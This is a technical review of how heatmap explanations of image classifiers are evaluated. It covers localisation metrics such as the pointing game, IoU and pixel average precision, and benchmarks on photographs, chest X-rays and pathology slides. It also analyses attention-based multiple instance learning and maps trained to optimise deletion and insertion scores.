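The pointing game checks only where the map's brightest point falls, so a map with a single bright pixel on a duck's beak scores as well as a map that covers the duck exactly.

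Intersection over union (IoU) also takes the size and shape of the highlighted region into account:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them.

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two regions don't overlap. But a heatmap fades gradually, so someone has to choose where the highlighted region ends. Software usually rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps every location at or above a threshold. If the annotation is a box, the software then draws the tightest box around those locations.

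In an invented example, a photograph has ten vertical strips of equal width, and a duck fills strips 3 to 8. Two heatmaps give the strips these values:

| Strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Map B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both maps score a hit in the pointing game, because strip 5 is on the duck. Their IoU depends on the threshold:

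| Threshold | IoU, map A | IoU, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Many benchmarks count an image as a success if the IoU is at least 0.5. With a heatmap threshold of 0.2, map B succeeds and map A fails. But each value in map A is the square of the corresponding value in map B, so the maps rank the strips identically and would get the same deletion and insertion scores. Each map matches the duck perfectly at its own best threshold.

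Pixel average precision avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them. At each threshold, it calculates the precision (how much of the highlighted region is on the object) and the recall (how much of the object the map highlights). The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Maps A and B get the same score.

### What survived of the progress in object localisation

Researchers have long used heatmaps from image-level classifiers to find objects, a task known as weakly supervised object localisation. Papers published after CAM reported steady gains. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the share of images with both the right class and a good enough box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%. On ImageNet it rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. Most of the new methods were designed to spread the map over more of the object. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, CutMix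 pastes patches from one training image into another, and ACoL erases the strongest features so that a second branch of the network has to use others.

In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the paper with the ducks and the water, Choe, Oh and colleagues examined how much of this progress was real. They found that the papers had chosen their thresholds differently. CAM used 0.2 and CutMix 0.15, while the HaS paper describes choosing a threshold after looking at a few examples. As with maps A and B, a method that only flattens the values can seem to locate objects better at a fixed threshold.

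The papers had also used location labels without counting them as supervision. Whole-image labels can't show which settings give the best boxes, so researchers had chosen settings by comparing the predicted boxes with annotated ones, in some cases those of the test set. A method with more settings can gain more from this tuning.

Some of the gains may have come from better classification, because the scores required the right class as well as the right box. In Choe and colleagues' own tests, HaS raised classification accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over CAM, while its localisation got worse.

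To make the comparison fair, they tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images, about 5 to 25 per class. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on each of three networks and three datasets. For ImageNet they used each method's best threshold and averaged the success rates at IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For CUB and OpenImages, another collection of photographs, they used pixel average precision. The table shows percentages averaged over the three networks.

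| Map | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| HaS | 62.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Model trained on the annotated images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

Choe and colleagues tested five later methods on all three datasets, and none beat CAM on average. Across the individual combinations of method, network and dataset, the later methods beat CAM in only 10 of 45 comparisons, and never on OpenImages.

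The centred blob is a control map, and it scores highly because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. CAM beat it by 14 points on average, which is a real advantage but a much smaller one than a score of 64.5 suggests. On the bird photographs, networks trained with randomly chosen settings often did worse than the blob.

The last row of the table shows a simple model that Choe and colleagues trained on the annotated images to find objects, instead of using those images to tune a heatmap method. It did better than every heatmap method on all three datasets, by a wide margin on birds. A developer who has some annotated images and wants to find objects should probably train a model on them.

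They also scored several gradient methods on OpenImages, after blurring the maps heavily. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5, pixel gradients 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2, while SmoothGrad scored lower than the blob. Guided backpropagation's maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Its localisation score was still within a point of that of pixel gradients, which had passed the randomisation check, so a developer who looked only at localisation scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

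### Choosing a model without boxes

Choe and colleagues' protocol still requires location labels, including 10,000 annotated images for ImageNet, and uses the test set to pick the best threshold. A developer who has only whole-image labels cannot follow it. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) tested an approach without location labels. They selected the network with the highest classification accuracy and used an algorithm to set the threshold from each map's values. On CUB, CAM's success rate at an IoU of 0.5 was 29.4%, compared with 69.2% when they made both choices using true boxes on separate validation images.

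Part of the difference comes from when training stops. In their experiments, localisation typically peaked early in training and then declined, while classification accuracy kept rising. The most accurate classifier therefore had maps that overlapped less with the birds than maps from earlier in training. These later maps may have been just as faithful, because the network may have learned to recognise species from smaller parts of the bird, in which case a faithful map should have shrunk too.

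Murtaza and colleagues proposed replacing the true boxes with automatically generated ones and tested three sources. Selective Search merges similar neighbouring areas of an image and needs no training. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text from the internet. A region proposal network is trained to find objects of any kind, using boxes that people drew on other collections of photographs. The table gives CAM's success rate in percent when both the model and the threshold were chosen using boxes from each source.

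| Source of boxes | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Region proposal network | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| CLIP | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| Selective Search | 22.8 | 45.9 |
| None | 29.4 | 46.8 |

Their conclusion that automatic boxes work about as well as true ones holds for two of the three sources, but Selective Search did worse than using no boxes. The threshold was the main problem, because models selected with Selective Search reached 61.2% and 63.6% when true test boxes set the threshold. The region proposal network depends on human-drawn boxes from other datasets, so only CLIP did well without them.

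The protocol has another weakness when Selective Search or the region proposal network supplies the boxes. Each proposes many boxes per image, and the protocol keeps those that contain the brightest point of a classifier's CAM map. If the classifier relied on water to recognise ducks, this step could choose a box around the water, and the protocol would then give higher scores to maps that highlight water. The problem was rare for birds, where the brightest point was inside the true box in 98.7% of validation images, compared with 88.1% on ImageNet.

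Localisation has improved since Choe and colleagues' comparison. A 2023 method called SAT reached 90.9% on CUB and 69.5% on ImageNet, using true boxes for validation. But SAT ran on a vision transformer and CAM on a ResNet50, so the improvement may come as much from the network as from the map.

Murtaza and colleagues also warn against scoring only by whether the IoU passes a cut-off. On ImageNet, CAM scored higher than HaS at a cut-off of 0.5 (64.1% vs. 63.8%), but HaS had the higher average IoU (58.5% vs. 57.9%).

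### Chest X-rays and scans

Medical comparisons are harder because experts disagree about where a lesion ends. In the test set of CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others independently outlined the same findings. The second group's average IoU with the reference was highest for enlarged hearts, at only 0.720, so a heatmap with an IoU of 0.7 would be about as good as an expert.

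Of seven heatmap methods, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 generally matched the reference best. Its IoU, averaged over the ten findings, was still 24.0% lower than the second group of radiologists' (95% interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower (95% interval 23.1% to 35.5%). Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap in hit rate for their convolutional network.

The gap varied by finding and was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and for atelectasis, where part of the lung has collapsed. Its hit rate wasn't significantly higher for any finding.

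Maps did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings. The maps' coarse grid probably explains some of this. Enlarging a 14 × 14 grid to cover an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide makes each cell about 143 pixels wide, so a small nodule may fit inside one cell.

Accuracy and localisation diverged widely for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The classifier separated X-rays with a device from those without one almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 out of 1, but the brightest point of the map was on the device only 35.5% of the time. A thin tube is hard to hit with a coarse map. The classifier may also have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill and likely to have a device. The localisation scores are compatible with either explanation.

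Other medical comparisons have also been unfavourable. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes how Arun and colleagues applied eight heatmap methods to X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. They concluded that the maps need more scrutiny before being used in such a high-risk field. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a radiologist's ratings of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads whole 3D scans. Only 37 of the maps highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

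*Reliable Saliency Maps for Weakly-Supervised Localization of Disease Patterns* (Möller, Kohl and colleagues, 2020) describes models that classified every sample correctly while their maps highlighted the wrong region. The researchers split training into two stages, optionally adding boxes, and the new maps located pneumonia significantly better than Grad-CAM did. Radiologists also rated the new maps more highly. But retraining changes the classifier as well as the map, so the original fault may have been in either.

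### Four combinations of overlap and faithfulness

The same ambiguity affects every localisation score. Suppose an annotator has outlined a duck in an image. The classifier may recognise ducks from the duck itself or from the water around it, and the heatmap may highlight either the duck or the water.

| Classifier relies on | Map highlights | Overlaps the outline | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | Duck | Yes | Yes |
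| Duck | Water | No | No |
| Water | Duck | Yes | No |
| Water | Water | No | Yes |

Faithful and unfaithful maps can each overlap the outline or miss it. The annotation shows where the duck is but contains no information about the classifier, so it can't distinguish faithful maps from unfaithful ones.

A localisation score can be higher for the less faithful of two methods. Suppose the classifier relies on the duck in 60 photographs and on the water in another 40. A method that always highlights the duck gets a hit rate of 100%, although 40 of its maps are wrong. A method that always highlights what the classifier used gets a hit rate of 60%.

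Treating overlap with the annotated object as a sign of faithfulness assumes that the classifier mostly relies on the object. This is reasonable for photographs of varied scenes, where few backgrounds predict the label well. It is least safe when developers suspect a shortcut, which is also when they most need the heatmap. If they are testing whether the classifier uses the lesion, they can't assume that it does.

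### People's attention as a heatmap

Eye tracking provides another kind of human reference. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used recordings of people's eye movements over 144 ImageNet photographs. People named the object in one task and explained why the label was right in another. The researchers blurred the points where people looked to make a human attention map for each photograph. They then treated these maps as heatmaps and ran deletion and insertion tests on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. The deletion test filled removed areas with random colours, and the insertion test started from a black image.

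The human maps scored lower on faithfulness than Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and classifiers use different features. Maps from the explaining task scored better than maps from the naming task, perhaps because people look at just enough of an object to name it but look for more evidence when they have to explain.

A human attention map is as plausible as a map can be, since it shows where people looked. It is also a control map, because it is made without the classifier. Grad-CAM's advantage over it is therefore evidence that Grad-CAM reflects something about these two networks beyond what a person would consider relevant in the image.

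The results were mostly reversed for object detectors, which are networks trained on boxes to find every car or truck in a street scene. Human attention maps usually scored better than the heatmaps on insertion, and for one of the two detectors they also did on deletion. Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors and people use similar information and that existing heatmap methods describe detectors badly. The results support the claim about heatmap methods better, since the heatmaps scored worse than a control. They are weaker evidence that detectors and people use similar information, because a detector's confidence that it has found a car depends on the car's pixels, so any map that covered the cars might have done well. A simple check would be to test a map that highlights each car's box evenly.

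Similarity to human attention also only weakly predicted how faithful individual detector maps were. For maps from two variants of Grad-CAM, its correlation with the insertion score was 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other. It did not correlate significantly with the deletion score.

Liu and colleagues then built a heatmap method with eight adjustable parameters and tuned them to imitate human attention. For the image classifiers, its maps usually resembled human attention more closely than Grad-CAM's did, but they were usually slightly less faithful to the model.

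### Heatmaps as segmentations

Some developers use the highlighted region of a heatmap as a rough outline of the object and train a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, on the result. In the 2025 workshop paper *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad argue that this approach is fragile by design. A classifier needs only enough evidence to name the class, such as a cat's face, whereas a segmentation has to include the whole cat. A map can therefore be faithful and still make a poor outline. If the classifier relies on water to recognise boats, the segmentation model may learn to label water as "boat".

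One study measured nine heatmap methods on the same ResNet-50. On CUB, average IoU with the true outlines ranged from 0.31 for KernelSHAP to 0.72 for Grad-CAM++. The methods also highlighted different regions from one another. On PASCAL VOC, the IoU between Grad-CAM's and LIME's regions was often below 0.4. Since the classifier was the same throughout, the maps can't all be faithful to it, but their IoU with the outlines doesn't show which ones are.

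Somani and Prasad also compared the maps with masks from SAM2, a general segmentation model, and report that Grad-CAM covered only 50% to 60% of the object on average on PASCAL VOC. Elsewhere they report an average IoU of 0.70 between Grad-CAM maps and the true outlines on the same dataset. A map's coverage of a mask can never be lower than its IoU with that mask, so the two figures must come from different thresholds or reflect differences between the SAM2 masks and the true outlines. How much of the object a map appears to miss therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

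As a remedy, Somani and Prasad propose combining several heatmaps and using the brightest and darkest locations to guide the segmentation model SAM2. This gave an average IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on full outlines. They attribute the success to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the maps. These changes make the final masks even less informative about the classifier, because SAM2 may outline a whole bird even if the classifier uses only its belly.

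They are less convincing when they suggest that segmentation quality can show whether the explanation is flawed, because, as they acknowledge, poor overlap may mean either a flawed map or a faithful map of a biased model.

*Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) proposes pixel gradients as an alternative to CAM for outlining objects. In one photograph, CAM left out about 71% of a bird, and pixel gradients highlighted most of the missing part. The paper describes the parts that CAM leaves out as not contributing to the prediction, but it identifies them by checking where the CAM map falls below 0.25, which assumes that CAM is right about the classifier. A large gradient on the bird's body means that the score responds to small changes there, so the body may have mattered to the prediction. Removing the body from the picture would test this better than either map does.

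### When an annotation does bear on faithfulness

An outline can help judge a map's faithfulness once edits to the image have shown that the score depends mainly on the outlined region. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a duck a score of 0.95. Painting out the duck lowers the score to 0.10, while painting out areas of the same shape elsewhere barely changes it. The duck on a blank background scores 0.93. The duck is necessary and almost sufficient for the high score, which rules out the two rows of the table in which the classifier relies on water. A map that is bright only on the water is therefore almost certainly unfaithful.

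Both edits are needed. If the duck on a blank background scored only 0.50, the surroundings would matter too, and a faithful map would have to extend beyond the duck's outline. A perfect IoU would then be evidence that the map is unfaithful. If painting out the duck had no effect, the classifier might not be using the duck, or it might be using both the duck and the water, when either is enough. The duck on a blank background would score low in the first case and high in the second.

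If the edits show that the annotated region does not affect the classifier's output, overlap between the map and that region is evidence that the map is unfaithful. This was the case for the heatmap that highlighted the tumour when the classifier had used only a printed letter.

Even when the outlined region does drive the classifier's score, IoU is often the wrong measure. In the ten-strip photograph, suppose the classifier relies only on the duck's head, in strips 5 and 6. Painting out the whole duck removes the head, so the edit correctly shows that the outlined region matters. With a threshold of 0.2, map A marks exactly strips 5 and 6 and gets an IoU of 0.33, which counts as a failure. Map B marks the whole duck and gets 1.00, although four of its six strips are irrelevant. The share of the map that falls inside the outline is a safer measure here, because leaving out parts the classifier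 doesn't use doesn't lower a map's score. But it doesn't show whether the map has found the right part, which a developer would have to test by editing the head and body separately.

A developer has to make the edits on each image, because a chest X-ray classifier may use the lesion in one patient and a drain in another. The developer could then calculate localisation scores only for images where removing the lesion lowers the classifier's score clearly more than removing similar areas does, and report how many images qualify. If only a few do, the classifier may be relying on something other than the lesions, or painting them out may have left some of the evidence behind.

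## Testing heatmaps of whole pathology slides

A scanned pathology slide contains between 100 million and 10 billion pixels, far too many for an ordinary image classifier. Developers therefore divide the tissue image into patches, often 256 × 256 pixels, and one slide can yield thousands of them. Usually the only label is the diagnosis for the whole slide. Pathology models learn from such labels by multiple instance learning (MIL), which treats a slide as a "bag" of patches.

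Many of these models weight the patches by "attention", and developers display the weights as a heatmap. Researchers disagree about what the weights mean. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, says attention highlights "decision-driving patches". *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) concludes that attention maps misrepresent how the model decides, and the way these models calculate their output supports that conclusion.

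### How one diagnosis trains the model

An encoder, usually a network trained beforehand on other images, turns patch *k* into a list of numbers *h*ₖ, its features. A small attention network then computes a score *u*ₖ from those features. In attention-based MIL (ABMIL), which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling introduced in 2018, the model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the features:

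*a*ₖ = exp(*u*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

*F* = Σₖ *a*ₖ *h*ₖ.

A classifier computes the slide's logit from *F*. Training adjusts both the classifier and the attention network to reduce errors in the predicted diagnosis. Training uses no labels showing which patches contain tumour, so the attention network learns whatever weighting makes the slide-level predictions more accurate.

A slide's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when the slide contains nothing abnormal, so every heatmap has a bright spot after the usual rescaling. In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) found strongly highlighted regions in the attention maps of tumour-free slides.

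### Attention is not contribution

Suppose the classifier is linear and has no constant term. The slide's logit *S* is then

*S* = *w* · *F* = Σₖ *a*ₖ (*w* · *h*ₖ) = Σₖ *a*ₖ *z*ₖ,

where *w* holds the classifier's weights and *z*ₖ is the logit the model would give to patch *k* alone. Each patch contributes its attention weight times its logit. This is the class activation map again, with patches instead of grid cells.

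In an invented slide with two patches, the slide's logit is 0.67:

| Measure | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Logit of the patch alone | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to the slide's logit | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Fall in the slide's logit after removal | −1.33 | 0.57 |

The attention heatmap is brightest on A, but B contributes 0.60 of the 0.67. Attention weights are also never negative, so the heatmap cannot show whether a bright patch counts for or against the diagnosis.

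The last row needs explaining. When a developer removes A, the remaining weight has to add up to 1 again, so B gets all of it and the logit rises to 2.0. In general, removing patch *k* lowers the logit by

*a*ₖ(*z*ₖ − *S*) / (1 − *a*ₖ),

provided that the other patches keep their attention scores, as they do in ABMIL. The logit falls only if the patch's own logit is higher than the slide's.

So even a map of exact contributions can do badly in a removal test. If A's logit were 1.0 instead of 0.1, A and B would contribute 0.70 and 0.60, and the slide's logit would be 1.30. Removing A, the larger contributor, would still raise the logit to 2.0. This happens because a patch's contribution is measured against features of zero, while the effect of removing it is measured against the weighted average of the remaining patches. MIL models accept bags of any size, so a test can drop a patch without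 putting black or blurred pixels in its place, but the result still depends on a reference value, which now comes from the other patches.

### Other ways to score a patch

Zhang, Meng and colleagues applied Grad-CAM's formula to ABMIL to get a score for each patch. With a linear classifier, the formula reduces to *a*ₖ*z*ₖ, which gives 0.07 and 0.60 in the example. They then computed this score for every class and applied a softmax to get a "probability" for the patch.

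The probability calculated for a patch depends on how many patches share the attention, so it isn't the probability that the patch contains tumour. Suppose the other class has a logit of 0. A patch with a logit of 2.0 and all of the attention gets a probability of 0.88. If 100 such patches share the attention equally, each contributes a logit of 0.02 and gets a probability of 0.505. Zhang and colleagues treated patches near 0.5 as uninformative and left them out of their heatmaps, which could hide a large tumour.

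They compared the new scores with attention by eye, on small areas from five slides. The slides came from CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients in which pathologists have outlined the tumours. The new scores matched the outlines better than attention did and removed most of the false highlights on tumour-free slides. This is evidence about plausibility, and five examples are too few to support much of a conclusion.

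Layer-wise relevance propagation can also trace the model's output back through the classifier and the attention step to the patches, giving each patch a positive or negative value. In 2024, Hense and colleagues used it in xMIL, a framework for explaining MIL models. They tested the maps by patch flipping, which is the deletion test applied to patches instead of pixels.

Relevance propagation is particularly useful for models such as TransMIL, a transformer in which patches exchange information before the model combines them. Multiplying attention by logit does not work for such a model because a patch has no fixed logit of its own. But the result of relevance propagation depends on the propagation rules the developer chooses for each layer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that MIL pooling can also weaken or distort gradients.

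Two simpler methods need only the model's output. Running each patch as its own bag gives *z*ₖ, which shows whether the patch would be sufficient by itself. This ignores attention, so a patch with almost no weight on the real slide can rank highest. Removing one patch at a time is a form of occlusion, so it misses redundant evidence, which is plentiful in a large tumour.

### Keeping or removing the selected patches

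The preprint *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) tests whether a selected set of patches is sufficient and necessary for the model's output. It adds a third property, recoverability, which means the output barely changes when an in-or-out choice replaces the graded values used to select the patches.

Recoverability matters when a viewer sees a region with a sharp boundary but the model used graded weights. Recoverability doesn't show that the region contains evidence because, as Li and Su point out, a recoverable selector could still pick background.

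They first examined an existing kind of model, an ABMIL classifier for BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides in seven classes. They searched for groups of patches that each preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. With groups of eight patches, 72.7% of the slides had at least two such groups with no patches in common. In these slides, as in the X-ray with two printed letters, any one of the groups is enough to preserve the prediction. When the groups came from the attention ranking, removing one lowered the score by 0.113 on average, and removing three lowered it by only 0.125.

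The main experiment covers nine datasets and nine model designs. Li and Su kept or removed the selected patches and measured the change in performance, using macro-F1 (the average F1 score over the classes) for diagnosis and a ranking score for survival prediction.

| Patches selected by | Change when only these remain | Change when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
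| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Attention clearly beat random choice, so it contains information about which patches matter. Removing the high-attention patches had little effect. This can happen even with a good map, when several groups of patches are each sufficient for the prediction, but Li and Su treat it as a failure. Integrated Gradients and one-at-a-time removal did slightly better than attention, with falls of 0.048 and 0.052, but one-at-a-time removal took 8.7 times as long.

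For the last row of the table, Li and Su retrained each model together with a selector that marks about 5% of the patches, so this row describes different models from the other rows. The selector also learns to favour patches that match written descriptions such as "gland formation", and its values reduce the influence of the other patches inside the model. The retrained model therefore depends more heavily on the selected patches by design. That could be a good reason to adopt the new model, but its selector can't explain an ABMIL model that a hospital already uses.

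Macro-F1 also measures sufficiency and necessity only indirectly. Both concern the model's output, but macro-F1 compares that output with the true labels. If keeping only the selected patches corrected ten wrong diagnoses and made ten correct ones wrong, macro-F1 could stay the same even though twenty predictions had changed.

Some of the preprint's numbers are also inconsistent. By its definitions, "keep-only macro-F1" and "evidence sufficiency" should be the same quantity when the task is diagnosis, but on BRACS the high-attention patches score 0.597 on one and 0.434 on the other.

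### Bags of digits with known evidence

In *CAR-MIL*, another preprint, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) also train a new model, which has two attention networks that share a classifier. One network learns to predict the label. The other learns to change the prediction while keeping its attention scores as close as possible to those of the first.

The researchers then removed patches from correctly classified slides. For CAR-MIL, they ranked the patches by the difference between the two attention maps, and the model's confidence fell smoothly. For ABMIL, they ranked them by attention, and the confidence did not fall steadily. This can happen because, under the removal formula, taking out a heavily weighted patch with a low logit raises the score. The curves are evidence against treating ABMIL's attention as importance. They don't show that CAR-MIL's map would explain ABMIL any better,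 because each curve describes a different model.

The preprint also tests maps on xMIL's synthetic bags of handwritten digits. In Four Bags, the label depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as 2 and 3. These rules determine which digits support the label and which count against it. The table shows the average precision of each map in percent, first for the supporting digits and then averaged over supporting and opposing digits.

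| Model and map | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL, random values | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| ABMIL, attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| ABMIL, each digit alone | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL, attention | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

In Chraki and colleagues' results on Four Bags, running each digit alone through the ordinary ABMIL model found the supporting digits slightly better than CAR-MIL's attention did. This contradicts their claim that CAR-MIL has the highest scores on both tasks.

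CAR-MIL scores much higher than ABMIL's attention on opposing digits because the researchers count low attention as evidence against the label, although irrelevant digits may also get low attention. Running the model on each digit alone closes most of that gap without retraining.

Adjacent Pairs is meant to test whether a map takes context into account, since a 4 is evidence when paired with a 3 but not with a 1. The 1 should rank above the 4 in a bag with a 1, a 2 and a 4, but below it in a bag with a 1, a 3 and a 4. CAR-MIL computes each image's attention score from that image alone, so it always ranks the same two images in the same order. Its higher score on this test therefore doesn't show that its attention map takes context into account.

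The benchmark also checks maps against the rule that produced the labels, which a model may not have learned. On Adjacent Pairs, ABMIL ranked a positive bag above a negative one only 85.7% of the time, so a faithful map of that model should sometimes differ from the rule. The preprint includes an additive model, whose output is the sum of its patch scores. Each score is exactly what that digit contributed to the output, yet the scores reached only 66.7% on the supporting digits in Adjacent Pairs.

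### Comparing attended patches with normal tissue

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, test the attention of a standard ABMIL model without changing the model. Their preprint asks whether a high-attention patch differs from similar normal tissue by more than chance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select the patches whose attention score exceeds a threshold that only 5% of patches from separate normal slides exceed.
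2. For each selected patch, find the three most similar patches in a reference set of 1,009 normal ones, and take the most central of the three.
3. Measure the distance between the features of the two patches, relative to the random variation among normal patches.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large, counting only cases in which the first two steps would have selected the same pair.

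The condition in the last step is necessary because the pair was not chosen at random. Selecting patches for high attention favours unusual ones, which can make an ordinary test find differences too easily. Choosing a similar reference patch makes differences harder to find. In a simulation with a very strict attention threshold, a test that did not account for the attention step produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

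On CAMELYON16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 57.0% of 1,962 high-attention patches on tumour slides and for 3.7% of 297 on normal slides. The remaining 43% of the patches on tumour slides may still contain tumour, because the test can miss real differences. There were only nine tumour slides, and they were relatively easy, all with large tumours and from one medical centre. Patches from the same slide are also not independent evidence.

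The test shows whether a patch is unusual, not whether the classifier based its diagnosis on it. The distance doesn't depend on the classifier, so patch A in the two-patch example could pass although it contributes only 0.07. A pen mark on the slide could also pass, because it looks nothing like normal tissue. Hashimoto and colleagues' method can find attended patches worth examining further, but establishing that the model relied on them requires removing them.

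### Agreement with tumour outlines

Comparing attention with the tumour outlines in CAMELYON16 gives a different result from the removal tests. In Chraki and colleagues' experiments, ABMIL's attention had an average precision of 93.2% for tumour patches, and the two versions of CAR-MIL scored 94.8% and 91.7%. A developer who looked only at these scores would see little wrong with ABMIL's attention, but the removal curves, which the preprint shows for other slides, suggest a clear problem.

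Li and Su report a much lower score for ABMIL's attention on CAMELYON16, a Dice of 0.421. Dice is twice the area of overlap between the map and the outline, divided by the sum of their areas. It drops when the map leaves out part of the tumour, while average precision depends only on how the patches rank. A map that highlights a small part of a tumour strongly and everything else weakly can therefore have high average precision and a low Dice score.

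GCE-MIL raised the Dice score to 0.547. Some of this gain may come from the written descriptions used in training, which make the map more plausible by steering the selector towards tissue a pathologist would recognise.

Sufficiency can also conflict with overlap. If a tumour fills a quarter of the tissue and a selector marks only 5% of the patches, its Dice score can't exceed 0.33, even if those patches alone are enough to produce the model's prediction.

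In Chraki and colleagues' experiments, TransMIL separated tumour slides from normal ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.9%, but its map had an average precision of only 28.2% for tumour patches. The map may misrepresent the model, or the model may use something outside the tumours. A developer could find out which by removing all the patches inside the tumour outlines and, in a separate test, removing the same number of normal patches. If the score drops sharply only when the tumour patches are removed, the model relies on the tumour and the map is wrong.

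Some studies rely on expert opinion without such a check. For *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed heatmaps and confirmed that the highlighted regions were consistent with tumour. The preprint describes this evidence as qualitative. It also favours its own model's maps over TransMIL's because they are more contiguous and spill less into the background. But a model could base its diagnosis on scattered cells, and then a faithful map would be scattered too. Testing whether the maps are faithful would take little computation, because a developer can store the encoder's features and rerun only the attention step and the classifier after removing patches.

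## Maps trained to score well on the tests

Researchers can calculate deletion and insertion scores for any map, so they can also use the scores as training objectives and search directly for the map that scores best. A good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness for such a map than for one made by another rule, because the search may have improved the score without finding what drove the prediction.

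### Selecting pixels at every size

In the preprint *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to draw maps with high insertion scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, treats the insertion test as a series of selection problems. For every *k*, the classifier should give a high score when all but the map's *k* highest-ranked pixels are replaced.

Trying every size during training would take too many runs of the classifier. But the insertion score is an average over the sizes, so the scores at a few random sizes give an unbiased estimate of it. Ra-NEM uses six sizes per image, one from each sixth of the range.

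Selecting the top *k* pixels also gives no useful gradient, because a small change in one pixel's map value usually leaves the selection, and therefore the score, unchanged. To get around this, Ra-NEM adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every map value before taking the *k* largest. This amounts to drawing *k* pixels without repeats, with brighter pixels more likely to come early. Ra-NEM then computes the score with a strict in-or-out mask, but computes the gradient as if the mask were a smooth S-shaped function of each pixel's distance from the cut-off. That function has a slope of 0.25 at the cut-off and about 0.02 four units away, so training mostly adjusts the pixels close to being selected or dropped.

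A separate explainer network computes the map values from the classifier's internal features. Training changes the explainer but not the classifier. For a ResNet50, training took about 12 minutes on 10,000 images. The explainer then computes each map in a few milliseconds.

A single ranking of patches can't always give the best set of every size. Suppose patches F and G together give a score of 0.9, patch E without that pair gives 0.3, and F or G alone gives 0. The best single patch is E, but the best pair is F and G, so no ranking gets both right. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the best sets often won't be nested in real models, and argue that any method that shows a single heatmap also assumes they are.

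### An equivalence that depends on the order of removal

The preprint also claims that if both tests use the same replacement, the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area, so optimising one optimises the other. This is true only because of how the preprint defines deletion. The text describes removing the most relevant pixels first, but after *i* removals, the formula keeps the highest-ranked pixels and drops the *i* lowest-ranked ones. That produces the insertion images in reverse order, so the two areas have to match.

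The claim is false for the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. In the earlier four-patch example, an optimiser trained on insertion could produce the order A, C, B, D, which has the best possible insertion score but a worse deletion score than C, A, B, D.

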